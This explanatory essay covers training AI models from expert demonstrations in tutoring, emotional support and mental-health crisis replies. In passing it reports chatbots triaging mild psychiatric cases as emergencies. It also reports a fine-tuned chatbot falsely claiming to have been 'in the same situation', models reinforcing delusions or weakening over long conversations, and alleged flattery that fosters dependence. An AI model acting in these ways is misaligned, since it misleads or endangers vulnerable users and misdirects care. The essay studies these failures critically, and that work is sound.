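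GPT-4o may also undervalue the experts. It scored their replies only 0.04 points above its own unguided ones, whereas the teachers in Wang and colleagues' study rated the experts about twice as high as unguided GPT-4. The comparison isn't exact, because that study used an earlier model and limited it to one sentence. Cho and colleagues also changed the definition of usefulness, adding the requirement to guide students toward correcting themselves "rather than directly providing the answer." One expert in the data helped a child with 15 − 6 by counting down to 9. A judge following the new definition would probably mark that reply down and favor guidance that recommends probing questions.

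GPT-4o wrote the guidance, wrote the replies in the first test and graded everything, so it may also have favored its own habits. The main results held when Grok 4 Fast, a model from a different company, graded the same replies. Cho and colleagues then repeated the first test with three Claude models from Anthropic, each of which wrote and graded its own material. The results depended on the model:

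- With Claude 3 Haiku, from early 2024, the teachers' method led to better replies than any guidance the model had extracted.
- With Claude Haiku 4.5, the extracted guidance did best, whether or not it was limited to three steps.
- With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the extracted guidance was not significantly better than guidance the model had written without seeing any conversations.

A weak model may be unable to learn the method from these conversations, and a stronger one may already have learned most of what they could teach it. Sonnet 4.5 is more than a year old, so GPT-4o's gain from the experts' replies is a poor predictor of what a current model would gain.

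### Did it learn a method or a manner?

Cho and colleagues argue that the model extracted the experts' method and didn't just copy their style. As evidence, they varied the number of conversations the model saw before writing its guidance. With one to three conversations, the replies based on that guidance scored near or below the experts' own, but with larger samples the scores rose and then leveled off. This pattern fits both explanations, because a model might also need several examples to pick up a style. Guidance written without any conversations led to replies about 0.4 points above the experts', so seeing one to three conversations apparently made the guidance worse. Perhaps the model mistook the details of those few cases for a general method.

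The researchers also replaced the extracted guidance with advice from elsewhere. Tips for tutors who teach writing did much worse, even after the researchers swapped in mathematical terms, which produced advice about "the entire piece of math." So not just any long list of tutoring tips will work. But general advice on correcting students, taken from the websites of two teaching centers, did about as well overall as the extracted guidance, with replies that were more caring but less useful. The extracted guidance did better overall than this general advice when GPT-4o could draw on 420 conversations instead of 320.

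The general tips also weaken the claim in the paper's title. They are advice, presumably written by people who work in teaching, whereas the three-step method is closer to a form, with menus of errors, strategies and intentions. That method worked well in the earlier study when a teacher or a model filled it in for each conversation. Nobody asked the teachers to write instructions for a beginner, so the study doesn't show that they couldn't write good ones.

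Among the human novices, the extracted guidance had a clear advantage over the teachers' method only in caring, and the two groups' replies were about equally useful. About 60% of the replies from novices with the extracted guidance opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try," compared with about 40% from novices whose guidance the model had written without seeing conversations. Such praise can't be what sets the experts apart, because "good try" was one of the phrases that identified the original tutors' replies. The tutor who awarded a point for the 10 cookies had also praised the child. Much of what these novices gained from the extracted guidance may therefore have been surface style.

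The first test gives better evidence for a method, since the extracted guidance made GPT-4o's replies more useful there than the teachers' method did. A more discriminating test would use conversations where the usual way of responding is wrong. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a tutor asks what someone should measure, the child says "the dimensional area," and the tutor marks it wrong because the expected answer was "area." Saying "good try" and asking probing questions would only confuse a child who was more or less right. The teachers' method covers this case, because its list of errors includes the possibility that the tutor is being too picky, and its strategies include affirming a correct answer. The eight extracted steps start with identifying the student's mistake and don't allow for the possibility that there isn't one.

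### When to ask for a reply and when to ask for reasons

It makes sense to ask experts for replies first, because a teacher can write a good reply without noticing how. Wang and colleagues' teachers needed only 2 to 10 minutes per conversation, including the time to record their decisions. An ordinary reply to the same situation is probably worth keeping too. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o the novice's and the expert's replies side by side to extract the guidance, although they didn't test how much the contrast helped.

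Reasons are most useful when we can't infer the teacher's judgment from the reply. We can't tell from "Let's try to draw a picture" whether the teacher thought the child had guessed or had misread the question, and a different diagnosis might have called for a different reply. Reasons also help with rare cases, such as the overly strict tutor, which a summary of several hundred conversations can easily miss.

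It is best to ask experts about a specific reply soon after they write it. When asked a general question such as "How do you handle mistakes?", they are likely to leave things out, as the surgeons did, and may also make things up. *Critical design choices in healthcare simulation education* warns that clinicians who can't recall their decisions may fill the gaps with faulty assumptions. Developers can check the stated reasons by having experts apply them to new conversations, as Wang and colleagues did. If an expert's next reply contradicts the reason they gave for the last one, the developer should ask about the difference before training a model on either.

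## Comforting someone in ordinary distress

To judge a comforting reply, we need to know how the other person took it. The best-known collection of demonstrations of comfort, ESConv (Emotional Support Conversation), therefore consists of whole conversations, with ratings of how the distressed person felt before and after. *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced the collection. *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026), a review of the field, counted 330 citations of it by June 2025, and researchers still train and test models on it. It covers the support that friends and relatives give each other after a breakup or a job loss. Developers ask clinicians to write replies for people in danger, who need a different kind of support.

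### Who did the comforting

The supporters in ESConv were crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay. Liu and colleagues thought most people aren't naturally good at giving support, so they wrote a tutorial with an exam. It had eleven parts, each with an excerpt from a conversation and a quiz question. Of 5,449 applicants, only 425 (7.8%) passed, though some of the others may have given up.

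The tutorial adapted Clara Hill's three-stage theory of counseling: exploration, insight and action. In the insight stage, the helper offers new interpretations of the person's behavior and feelings. The researchers considered this too risky for beginners and replaced it with comforting. Supporters learned to find out what was wrong, comfort the person and then help them decide what to do, changing the order when needed.

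The supporters also learned eight strategies: asking questions, restating what the person said, naming their feelings, sharing a similar experience, reassuring them, making suggestions, giving information, and a catch-all category that included pleasantries. Supporters had to pick a strategy before writing each message, so ESConv contains a strategy label for every supporter message.

The people seeking help were crowdworkers too, and in about three-quarters of the conversations they described a current problem. They rated the intensity of their emotion from 1 to 5 before and after each conversation, and rated the supporter's helpfulness after every two messages.

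Liu and colleagues collected 2,472 conversations and discarded those that the seeker hadn't finished or that had fewer than 16 messages, which left 1,342. A program then kept 1,053 of these, mainly by requiring each to meet at least three of four criteria: the seeker's distress fell by at least a point, the seeker felt understood, the supporter stayed on topic, and the supporter's messages averaged at least eight words. Three trained people also judged 100 conversations, and the program's judgments agreed moderately with theirs (average kappa 0.58).

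In the conversations that remained, average distress fell from 4.04 to 2.14. This drop is weaker evidence of the supporters' skill than it seems, because the program had selected conversations partly for falling distress. The researchers also changed the ratings in about 120 conversations, mostly because they believed the seeker had read the scale backwards. They also had no comparison group who talked to untrained supporters, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from the supporters' training rather than from having someone to talk to.

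### What the labels add

To test the labels, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BlenderBot, a small chatbot from 2020, in two ways. One version learned from the conversations alone, and the other learned to predict a strategy before writing a message that fitted it. People chatted with two versions and said which one's support they preferred. Each comparison used 100 conversations.

The version that predicted strategies beat the original BlenderBot by 73 to 20, and the rest were ties. It beat the version trained without labels by only 51 to 34, a lead that could be due to chance. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from the conversations rather than the labels.

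A third comparison isolated the effect of timing. One version of the chatbot chose its own strategies, and the other chose them at random in the same proportions as the human supporters. People preferred the first version by 56 to 36. The difference was largest for suggestions (48 to 27) and smallest for comforting (47 to 39). This makes sense because a sympathetic remark is rarely out of place in such a conversation, while a suggestion can easily come too early.

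The labels don't record why the supporter chose each strategy, and a chatbot shouldn't copy some of the strategies at all. In about 9% of their messages, supporters share an experience of their own. The fine-tuned chatbot learned to do this too, and falsely told a user who was worried about a friend's drinking that it had been "in the same situation." This might have been true and comforting from a human supporter. Developers who train on human conversations should remove or rewrite such messages first.

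### Feeling empathy and expressing it

If only 7.8% of applicants could pass the exam, a developer who collects replies from ordinary people will probably get many poor demonstrations. *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence of this. In its Lend an Ear experiment, 968 American adults each had three short text conversations (2,904 in all) in which they were asked to support characters played by GPT-4o. The characters had lost a job, missed a promotion, felt undervalued at work, learned that their mother had cancer, or lost their father.

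GPT-4o was also the model judge. It scored each conversation on three behaviors that tend to make people feel heard (encouraging them to say more, acknowledging their feelings and showing understanding) and three that don't (giving advice nobody asked for, turning the conversation to oneself and dismissing feelings). The overall score subtracts the second group from the first and can range from −12 to 12. Before training, participants' scores ranged from −11 to 12.

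When participants rated themselves after each conversation, 87% said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much," and 74% said the same about encouraging the other person to say more. The judge found that only 9% and 18%, respectively, had done so effectively. The size of that gap depends on how strict the judge was, but the participants' ratings also had almost no correlation with the judge's. A questionnaire about how empathic they were in general barely predicted the judge's ratings either. A developer therefore can't find good demonstrators by asking people how empathic they are.

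One participant began by telling a woman whose mother had just received a cancer diagnosis, "my mom was diagnosed with cancer last year." They advised her to take a leave of absence and described their own trip home. The participant was probably sincere, but much of the conversation became about them. Two conversations later, after coaching, the same person asked a man whose father had died, "what did you want him to know the most?" The man said he wished he had told his father how much he looked up to him. The participant still ended by saying that the father wouldn't want him to feel sad, which comes close to dismissing his sadness.

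### Videos and personal feedback

Between conversations, one group of participants got no help. A second watched two videos by an expert in empathic communication, about a minute and a half in total. A third got written feedback from a GPT-4o coach on the conversation they had just had, and could ask it questions. A fourth got both the videos and the coaching. Kumar and colleagues counted someone as reliably improved if their average score in the second and third conversations exceeded their first score by more than random variation would explain, which they estimated from the group without help.

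| Help between conversations | Reliably improved | Reliably declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| Videos | 9.0% | 1.6% |
| Personal feedback | 21.6% | 0.4% |
| Both | 26.3% | 0.4% |

Personal feedback helped more people than the videos did, but even with both, about three-quarters of participants didn't meet the strict test for reliable individual improvement. Average scores still rose by 0.55 standard deviations with the videos, 0.98 with feedback and 1.26 with both.

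The videos, one of which told viewers to stop trying to cheer their friends up, reduced unwanted advice about as much as the coach did. But the coach had nearly three times as much effect on how well people encouraged the other person to talk. A general instruction may be enough to break a habit, while learning what to do instead seems to take feedback on one's own attempts. The coach also suggested phrases. Participants rarely copied a whole phrase, but about a quarter of the later conversations reused a fragment of at least three words, such as "it sounds like."

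These learners were people with decades of practice in talking to others, so a model might respond quite differently to the same instruction or feedback. The experiment also had no group that studied good conversations without commentary, so it doesn't show whether examples alone would have worked as well.

The same model served as coach and judge and used the same six behaviors for both, so people were coached on what they would be scored on. To check whether the scores matched human judgment, the researchers asked 150 other people which of two conversations would make someone feel more heard. When the scores differed by about five points, they chose the higher-scoring conversation 73% of the time. Feedback raised scores by an average of 2.9 points, and Kumar and colleagues estimate that an outsider would prefer the coached conversation about two-thirds of the time, though their fitted curve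 puts it closer to 58%.

The characters' scripts also biased the experiment against advice. In each script, friends had offered reassurance, but the character needed someone to acknowledge the pain. Many real people have had enough acknowledgment and want to know what to do.

Models can write the demonstrations instead, since blinded judges often rate models' replies as more empathic than the average person's. *An Offline Mobile Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (2025) describes about 3,700 conversations made this way, in which one model plays the person in distress, another picks a strategy and a third writes the reply. When Kumar and colleagues had four models play the supporter, the models scored well, but their messages were much more alike than those in the best human conversations. If all the demonstrations share the same phrasing, a model that learns from them has little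 to help it separate the judgment from the style.

### From conversations to written skills

A developer could also extract written guidance from good conversations, as Cho and colleagues did with tutoring. Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *ESC-Skills*, did this with 910 conversations from ESConv and 196 from a companion set of failed ones. Their method also takes account of how the person responded to each message:

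1. Claude Opus labels the seeker's state before each supporter message, what the supporter did, and how the seeker changed afterward. For example, a unit might consist of self-blame, then reassurance, then relief. This produced 17,858 units, of which 10,181 showed a clear change for better or worse.
2. The method groups the units that showed a clear change by state and action, and drops groups with fewer than five. This left 258 groups, which the researchers call prototypes. Each comes with the share of its units in which the seeker changed for the better.
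3. It clusters similar prototypes, and Claude writes one document for each cluster. The document explains when to use the skill, what to do and what to avoid, with examples. This produced 27 skills, on matters such as grief, self-blame and resistance to help.

About 95% of the clear changes were for the better, which is unsurprising because ESConv had kept mostly successful conversations and merely answering in more detail counted as an improvement. A 100% success rate in a small group is therefore weak evidence. One prototype with that rate has only nine units, and nine picked at random would all be positive about 64% of the time. The failures are more informative. When supporters offered defensive people another way of looking at their situation, it went well only 48% of the time.

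Zhu and colleagues then gave the skills to several models and had each model talk with 100 simulated people. The simulation scored each person's emotional state from 0 to 100. The table shows the results for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus. A conversation counts as a success if the person's score ended at 100 and as a failure if it ended below 10.

| Guidance | Average score | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
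| None | 66.4 | 13 | 14 |
| Skills written by people | 62.2 | 15 | 19 |
| First 27 skills | 61.1 | 15 | 19 |
| Revised, without verification | 66.1 | 15 | 16 |
| Revised, with verification | 72.1 | 31 | 12 |

The first 27 skills made the average worse, even though they came from mostly successful conversations. The researchers suspect that the skills were too rigid and made the model less responsive to changes in the other person. To revise the skills, they ran 500 more simulated conversations and had Claude, which could read the simulated people's private thoughts, work out what had gone wrong. Claude recommended rewriting nine skills and adding twelve.

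In the version with verification, the researchers then tested each rewritten or new skill with 15 of the most difficult simulated people. They kept a skill only if every conversation succeeded or if it raised the average score within three attempts. All nine rewritten skills and seven of the twelve new ones passed, bringing the total number of skills to 34. Without this step, the revision only brought Qwen back to about where it had started.

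Most other models gained less. The average rose by about half a point for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but by 12.6 points for the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Three people who rated individual replies also found small improvements for Qwen and GPT-5.4 and a larger one for Haiku. The verification and the final test used the same kind of simulation, so some of the gain in conversation scores may come from skills that work especially well with simulated people.

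The skills also doubled how often Qwen chose the same strategy as ESConv's human supporter, from 11.5% to 23.6%. That is still low, since questions make up 20.9% of the supporter messages in the original release and a program that always guessed "question" would do nearly as well. Either the skills capture little about when supporters use each strategy, or several strategies would usually have worked.

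### When sympathy comes too late

In one test conversation, someone who wanted to return to work after two years of retirement had received some general suggestions and asked whether this meant "like baby steps...right." Qwen without skills replied that it made complete sense to feel nervous, as did Qwen with each of four other sets of skills, including the set written by people. With the 34 revised skills, Qwen agreed about the baby steps and suggested updating a resume or spending ten minutes on a job board.

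Participants in Lend an Ear often gave advice too early, while the models here kept sympathizing after the person had asked for advice. Demonstrations that teach people to hold back advice could therefore make a model worse. The model may need more examples of a supporter who stops sympathizing and gives advice when asked.

The skill that produced the better reply is a 461-line document. Its first rule is that when someone asks "how do I" or "what should I do," the reply must begin with concrete guidance and leave any acknowledgment of feelings for afterward. This works for the job seeker, but it would be a cold way to answer someone who has just written, "My dad died an hour ago. What should I do?" Another exception could cover that case, and the document already has many, along with limits on length and a "poetry budget."

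### Why a single reply is a weak demonstration

Suppose a user writes that she didn't get the team-leader job after six years at the company. The assistant replies, "That's so frustrating. It might help to ask your manager what would make you a stronger candidate next time." She answers, "I did ask. She said it was about fit." She has had to explain why the advice won't work, and the assistant still doesn't know what is upsetting her most.

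The assistant could instead reply, "That's so frustrating, after six years. What's bothering you most about it?" She answers, "I promised my kids we'd get a place with a garden if I got it. They'll ask tonight. What do I tell them?" Her pressing problem is the conversation with her children, and she has asked for help with it, so the assistant should now suggest something she could say. Another question about her feelings would be as badly timed as the early advice was.

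The advantage of asking the question appears in her next message, which a collection of single replies doesn't include. Someone who compared only the two first replies might well prefer the advice, since it includes sympathy and a sensible suggestion, while the other reply is only a question. A model trained on the question alone could also learn to answer every disappointment with a question, so the developer needs to include the following turn, in which the assistant stops asking and helps.

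### Crediting an early reply for a later effect

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on whole conversations doesn't identify which messages helped. A single score for the whole conversation doesn't either, because it rewards a useful question and a clumsy remark two turns later equally. *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to divide the credit among messages. The model practices on a simulated user instead of learning from demonstrations, and a model judge scores how much the user still needs to feel understood, to feel comforted and to get active support. All three scores are zero when the user needs nothing more.

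The distance from that point after turn *t* is

*φ*ₜ = √(*x*ₜ² + *y*ₜ² + *z*ₜ²),

and the immediate reward for a reply is the amount by which it reduces the distance, *r*ₜ = *φ*ₜ₋₁ − *φ*ₜ. To include later effects, the method also calculates a return, which adds the rewards of all later turns and discounts them by 5% per turn:

*R*ₜ = *r*ₜ + 0.95 *r*ₜ₊₁ + 0.95² *r*ₜ₊₂ + …

We can try this on the woman who didn't get the job, with invented numbers. Suppose she starts at a distance of 10. The early advice brings her to 9, where she stays for the next two turns, so the rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The question leaves her at 10, but the next two replies bring her to 8 and then 4, so the rewards are 0, 2 and 4. The advice has the higher immediate reward, 1 against 0, but the question has the higher return, 0.95 × 2 + 0.95² × 4, or about 5.5, against 1.

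MICA uses both measures. It compares each return with the returns at the same turn in other conversations that began the same way, and each immediate reward with the rewards at every turn of those conversations. It expresses both comparisons in standard deviations from the average and takes their mean. With only our two conversations (the researchers used four at a time), the question gets about 0.10 and the advice about −0.56. Training would therefore make the question more likely and the advice less likely.

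The return also gives the question credit for the good replies that followed, though the model might have written those badly. Comparing several conversations should partly average this out, but four is a small sample.

Zhang and colleagues compared MICA with methods that add up the same rewards and score each conversation as a whole, including GRPO, a common one. On a test of long supportive conversations, the model Qwen3-32B scored 68.9 before training, 73.6 after training with GRPO, and 84.2 after training with MICA. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B went from 15.7 to 28.2 with GRPO and to 58.2 with MICA. Training with a different judge changed the results by less than three points.

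However, the test came from the same simulated environment as the training, and no real users took part. On two separate tests of emotional understanding, MICA raised the models' scores by only 1.3 to 4.2 points.

### People who are harder to comfort

ESC-Skills and MICA both depend on simulated people who behave like real ones. Heo, Jin and Jo argue in *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026) that most simulated help-seekers are too easy to help, because they explain their problems clearly and cooperate with whatever the supporter tries. They trained a more varied simulator on 8,868 conversations from Reddit support groups. It follows a profile of nine features, including how much the person resists help, how much they disclose, how long their messages are and whether they swear.

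Seven models then played the supporter. Five were versions of the small model Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on different collections of supportive conversations, one of them ESConv. With cooperative help-seekers from earlier simulators, all seven got similarly high scores for their supportive skills. With the new simulator, these scores fell sharply and the ranking changed. The models wrote about as fluently as before, but their suggestions and information got much worse. They tended to apologize repeatedly to resistant help-seekers and to keep asking questions of those who said little.

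A model judge might have marked the supporters down because the other person was in a bad mood. To check this, two graduate students in clinical psychology scored 60 of the conversations, and their scores dropped even more than the judge's on four of the five skills. But it is harder to make a useful suggestion to someone who answers "Idk," and a skilled human supporter would probably have scored lower with these people too, though Heo and colleagues didn't test human supporters. Their simulator follows its profiles imperfectly, so the results are better evidence that variety matters than that any particular trait causes the drop.

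ESConv contains few demonstrations of how to handle such people, partly because its filters removed conversations that the seeker abandoned and most of those in which the seeker felt no better. The seeker's messages also had to average at least six words. These filters would exclude a patient, well-judged reply to someone who typed three words at a time and then left, even if nobody could have done better. To get such demonstrations, a developer would have to seek out these conversations and have skilled people judge each reply by what was possible at that point.

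## Clinicians writing replies for people in crisis

A curious question is often the best first reply to someone who has missed a promotion, but it could do harm if someone hasn't slept for two nights and says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the second example and admits that ChatGPT might not recognize the danger and might reinforce the belief by exploring it. A better reply would explain that going without sleep is dangerous and recommend rest before anything else.

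On October 3, 2025, about five weeks later, OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better in three kinds of conversation. The first involves signs of psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania (abnormally high energy and confidence). The second involves self-harm and suicide. The third involves emotional reliance, an attachment to the chatbot that harms the user's relationships or well-being or interferes with their obligations.

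OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped improve the model's replies. Some wrote ideal replies to difficult messages. Others analyzed the model's replies, rated them for safety or gave general advice. OpenAI did not say how many clinicians wrote replies, how many replies they wrote or which training method it used.

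### Telling and showing

OpenAI also wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies. They describe the signs of each type of sensitive conversation and the replies OpenAI does and doesn't want. Outside experts reviewed the definitions, and OpenAI used the guides to train and score the model.

The guide on emotional reliance, for example, separates healthy use of ChatGPT from exclusive attachment to it. Using ChatGPT to rehearse a difficult conversation with a sister would presumably count as healthy, but no longer calling her because ChatGPT is easier to talk to would not.

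Guides and demonstrations can make up for each other's weaknesses. The rule "Don't affirm a delusion" leaves open whether to contradict it, change the subject or ask how long the person has felt this way. A clinician's reply can show which to do, and in what tone. But a reply that contradicts one delusion doesn't show when else to do so, and a model might also contradict a widow who feels that her husband is watching over her. A guide can explain that her case is different.

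### A user who thinks aircraft are stealing their thoughts

OpenAI published two replies from the updated model. One answers a user who writes that aircraft are targeting them, stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones, and begs for a way to make it stop. The model thanks the user and says plainly that no aircraft or outside force can do this. It offers five steps for calming down, including naming things the user can see. It then explains that stress can make normal things feel hostile, suggests people to talk to, gives the number of the US crisis line and asks what feels most frightening.

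Rules could have produced much of this. "Give a crisis line," "suggest someone to talk to" and "include a calming exercise" are easy to write down and check, as is a ban on agreeing with the delusion.

Deciding what to contradict took more judgment. The reply flatly denies that anything is putting thoughts into the user's head, but it allows that the aircraft they noticed may still seem unexplained. The model has no way to check what the user saw, and arguing about it would probably have lost the user's trust for little gain. A rule to contradict delusions would have led the model to dispute the aircraft too, and a rule against arguing would have left the user's worst fear unanswered.

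Other choices are more doubtful. The reply is more than 350 words long and contains three lists, which is a lot to read in a panic. It attributes the user's experience to stress and an overloaded brain, although feeling that something is inserting thoughts into your mind is a classic symptom of psychosis. It suggests a doctor only "if these thoughts keep scaring you," but a clinician might want the user to see one today. The closing question might turn the user's attention from the aircraft to their own fear, or it might get them to elaborate on the delusion. A model trained on this reply would learn the lists and the mild advice along with the careful choice of what to deny.

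### Three sets of results

OpenAI compared the October model with the August version of GPT-5 in automated tests and in estimates from live traffic. Clinicians compared the October model with the older GPT-4o.

| Area | Automated tests: compliant replies, August to October | Clinicians: undesired replies, compared with GPT-4o | Live traffic: estimated noncompliant replies, compared with August |
|---|---|---|---|
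| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% to 92% | 39% fewer (677 replies) | 65% fewer |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% to 91% | 52% fewer (630 replies) | 65% fewer |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 97% | 42% fewer (507 replies) | About 80% fewer |

Each automated test used more than 1,000 difficult conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that models graded the tests against OpenAI's own policies, and that OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly. Choosing those cases exaggerates the improvement. If a teacher builds an exam from the questions one student got wrong, another student who is no better overall will still beat the first. This selection probably can't account for the whole rise from 27% to 92%, but there is no reason to expect a similar rise in typical conversations.

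The clinicians saw a smaller improvement. In the automated mental health test, noncompliant replies fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, while the clinicians found 39% fewer undesired replies. If anything, their figure should have been larger, because OpenAI had already reported that GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. The comparison is rough because the conversations may have differed, but the clinicians may have been stricter than the model judge. OpenAI also published only the relative change, so the 39% reduction could mean a fall from 50% to about 30%, or from 10% to about 6%.

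The live estimates are uncertain because these conversations are rare. OpenAI estimated that about 1 message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the other messages would raise about 100 false alarms for every real case. The live figure for self-harm also includes the effect of other safeguards that OpenAI introduced around the same time.

A reply counts as "compliant" if it follows OpenAI's guides. If a guide is wrong about what helps, a model that learns the mistake will score well for it. The clinicians' ratings are a partial check, but OpenAI didn't report whether users sought help, felt better or came to harm. It also didn't test a model trained with the guides alone, so the results don't show how much the clinicians' demonstrations added.

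There is little evidence about patients, and it comes from other studies. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* searched the records of a large US medical provider and found that conversations with AI that worsened psychosis were most common among patients in their first episode. Many cases followed the release of GPT-4o, though the study can't show that the model caused them.

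### When clinicians disagree about a reply

OpenAI's clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. How far this exceeds chance depends on the share of replies they approved, which OpenAI didn't publish.

If three clinicians judge whether each reply is acceptable, either they all agree, and so do all three pairs, or they split two to one, and only one pair agrees. For pairs to agree 71% to 77% of the time, the three must split on about 35% to 44% of replies. Even two clinicians who both approve of a reply might have written quite different ones themselves.

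In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) investigated why experts disagree. Three psychiatrists scored 360 replies from four models on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. Only about 27% of the variation in their scores reflected real differences between replies. They disagreed most about replies to people with hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, and least about ADHD.

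In interviews, the first psychiatrist reported looking above all for anything that could hurt someone. The second worried about replies so cold that the person closes the chat and doesn't try again. The third stressed cultural context and wanted the model to state explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, so this psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 for setting boundaries. The first psychiatrist thought it was enough to suggest professional help without claiming to provide therapy. When the first gave a 4, the third nearly always gave a 2, so the average of 3 matched neither psychiatrist's judgment.

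Some of this disagreement is only a difference in strictness, which would disappear if the psychiatrists compared two replies and picked the better one, but a preference for explicit disclaimers would remain.

A developer has several options when experts disagree, and OpenAI did not announce which it chose:

- **Take the majority verdict.** This is simple, but the majority may favor one approach to care in one case and another in the next. It also lets two clinicians who find a reply adequate overrule one who thinks it dangerous.
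- **Keep several acceptable replies.** This preserves the disagreement, but a model trained on replies with and without a disclaimer will probably include one only some of the time. Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts declare their approach before they start, so that developers can label each rating with it. A crisis line could then choose the approach that suits its callers. A general chatbot would have to guess which one a user needs.
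- **Train only on agreed cases.** This removes contradictory lessons, but with three clinicians it could discard more than a third of the replies. If the pattern in Jafari and colleagues' study holds, it would remove the most from conversations about suicide and psychosis.

It probably makes sense to combine a written guide with clinicians' example replies. Nearly all clinicians would agree that a reply must not encourage suicide or confirm someone's belief that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, so developers can put those limits in the guide. They can then keep several good replies that stay within the limits, and have people review the cases where only one expert sees a danger.

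### The same request with a different history

A father asks ChatGPT to help him write letters for his children to open on their future birthdays. Ordinarily the assistant should help. But if he wrote an hour earlier that his family would be better off without him, it should stop and ask whether he is thinking of killing himself. A model can't learn this difference from demonstrations that contain only the request. The developer needs pairs of conversations that end with the same message but call for different replies.

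A second problem, which OpenAI admitted in August 2025, is that safety training can become less effective as a conversation goes on, so a model that gives a crisis line at first might eventually give a harmful answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes tests for this that use long conversations already containing bad replies from older models. To answer well, the new model has to depart from earlier replies that appear to be its own. GPT-5.1 Instant, released about two weeks after OpenAI announced the October results, did slightly worse on the mental health and emotional reliance tests than the October model had.

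By 2026, OpenAI was also using simulated users who react to what the model writes. The scores have gone down as well as up. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on ChatGPT's August update, shows that the share of acceptable replies in deliberately difficult self-harm conversations fell from 96.7% with the previous model to 90.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI saw no such rise in failures in its trials with real users and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

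The scores are hard to compare over time because, as OpenAI warns, its tests and graders change. GPT-5.5 Instant got 91.3% on the self-harm test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026), but 83.9% in the August report.

Warning signs can also appear across separate conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries," short factual notes that a model writes about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Clinicians advised on when to create a note and how long ChatGPT should consider it. In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

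The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a summary could lead the model to treat a harmless request as suspicious. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, reports significant further gains in conversations where typically no single message reveals the risk.

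### What outsiders found

Independent tests support some of this progress. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, simulated more than 50,000 conversations. It found leading models far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions, according to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026). But most still helped too readily with farewell notes and similar writing when the user's distress should have been apparent. The father's birthday letters are this kind of request.

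*DelusionEval* (2026) found less encouraging results in tests built from the transcripts of 18 people who reported that chatbot conversations had drawn them deeper into delusions. Newer models did not consistently do better than older ones, nor did larger models or models that reason before answering. Real transcripts may contain gradual shifts that simulated users don't reproduce, but 18 people who came forward are unlikely to be typical.

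Models can also be too cautious. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) gave chatbots 112 invented cases, which 50 clinicians had rated for urgency. The chatbots recognized most emergencies but often treated milder cases as more urgent than they were. A model could develop this pattern by learning to send people to emergency services whenever they mention certain symptoms. To prevent that, developers need demonstrations in which someone mentions a frightening thought and the right response is an ordinary conversation.

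### The states' lawsuits

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. The main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), is that OpenAI made unfounded claims, especially to parents, that harmful products were safe. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and promoted, assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

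OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections," according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It added that no system can be perfect and that it wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger safeguards and parental controls.

The states also argue that OpenAI uses flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent. That argument is relevant to the other reply OpenAI published in October 2025, to a user who preferred talking to AI over real people. The reply states that the model is there to add to what people give the user, not to replace them, and that the user deserves connection with others. It also includes the sentence "I'm really glad you enjoy talking with me" and ends with a question about what made these conversations feel easier. One clinician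 might cut both sentences because they invite the user to stay, while another might keep them because a user who finds the reply cold may leave before taking in the advice.

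## Declining a request

An assistant that won't help with a farewell note has to turn down someone who may already feel rejected. Most refusals are less delicate, but people soften those too. If a neighbor asks you to feed her cat this weekend, you might reply, "Oh, I'd love to, she's such a sweet cat. I'm so sorry, though, I'll probably be at my sister's. Have you tried Tom next door?" You've declined without using the word "no," through a friendly opening, an apology, a hedge ("probably"), a reason and an alternative.

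Linguists explain this softening with the idea of face, the self-image a person claims in front of others. The sociologist Erving Goffman introduced the term. Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson later divided it into positive face, the wish to be valued, and negative face, the wish to act without interference. A refusal threatens both because it rejects what the other person hoped for and gets in the way of their plans.

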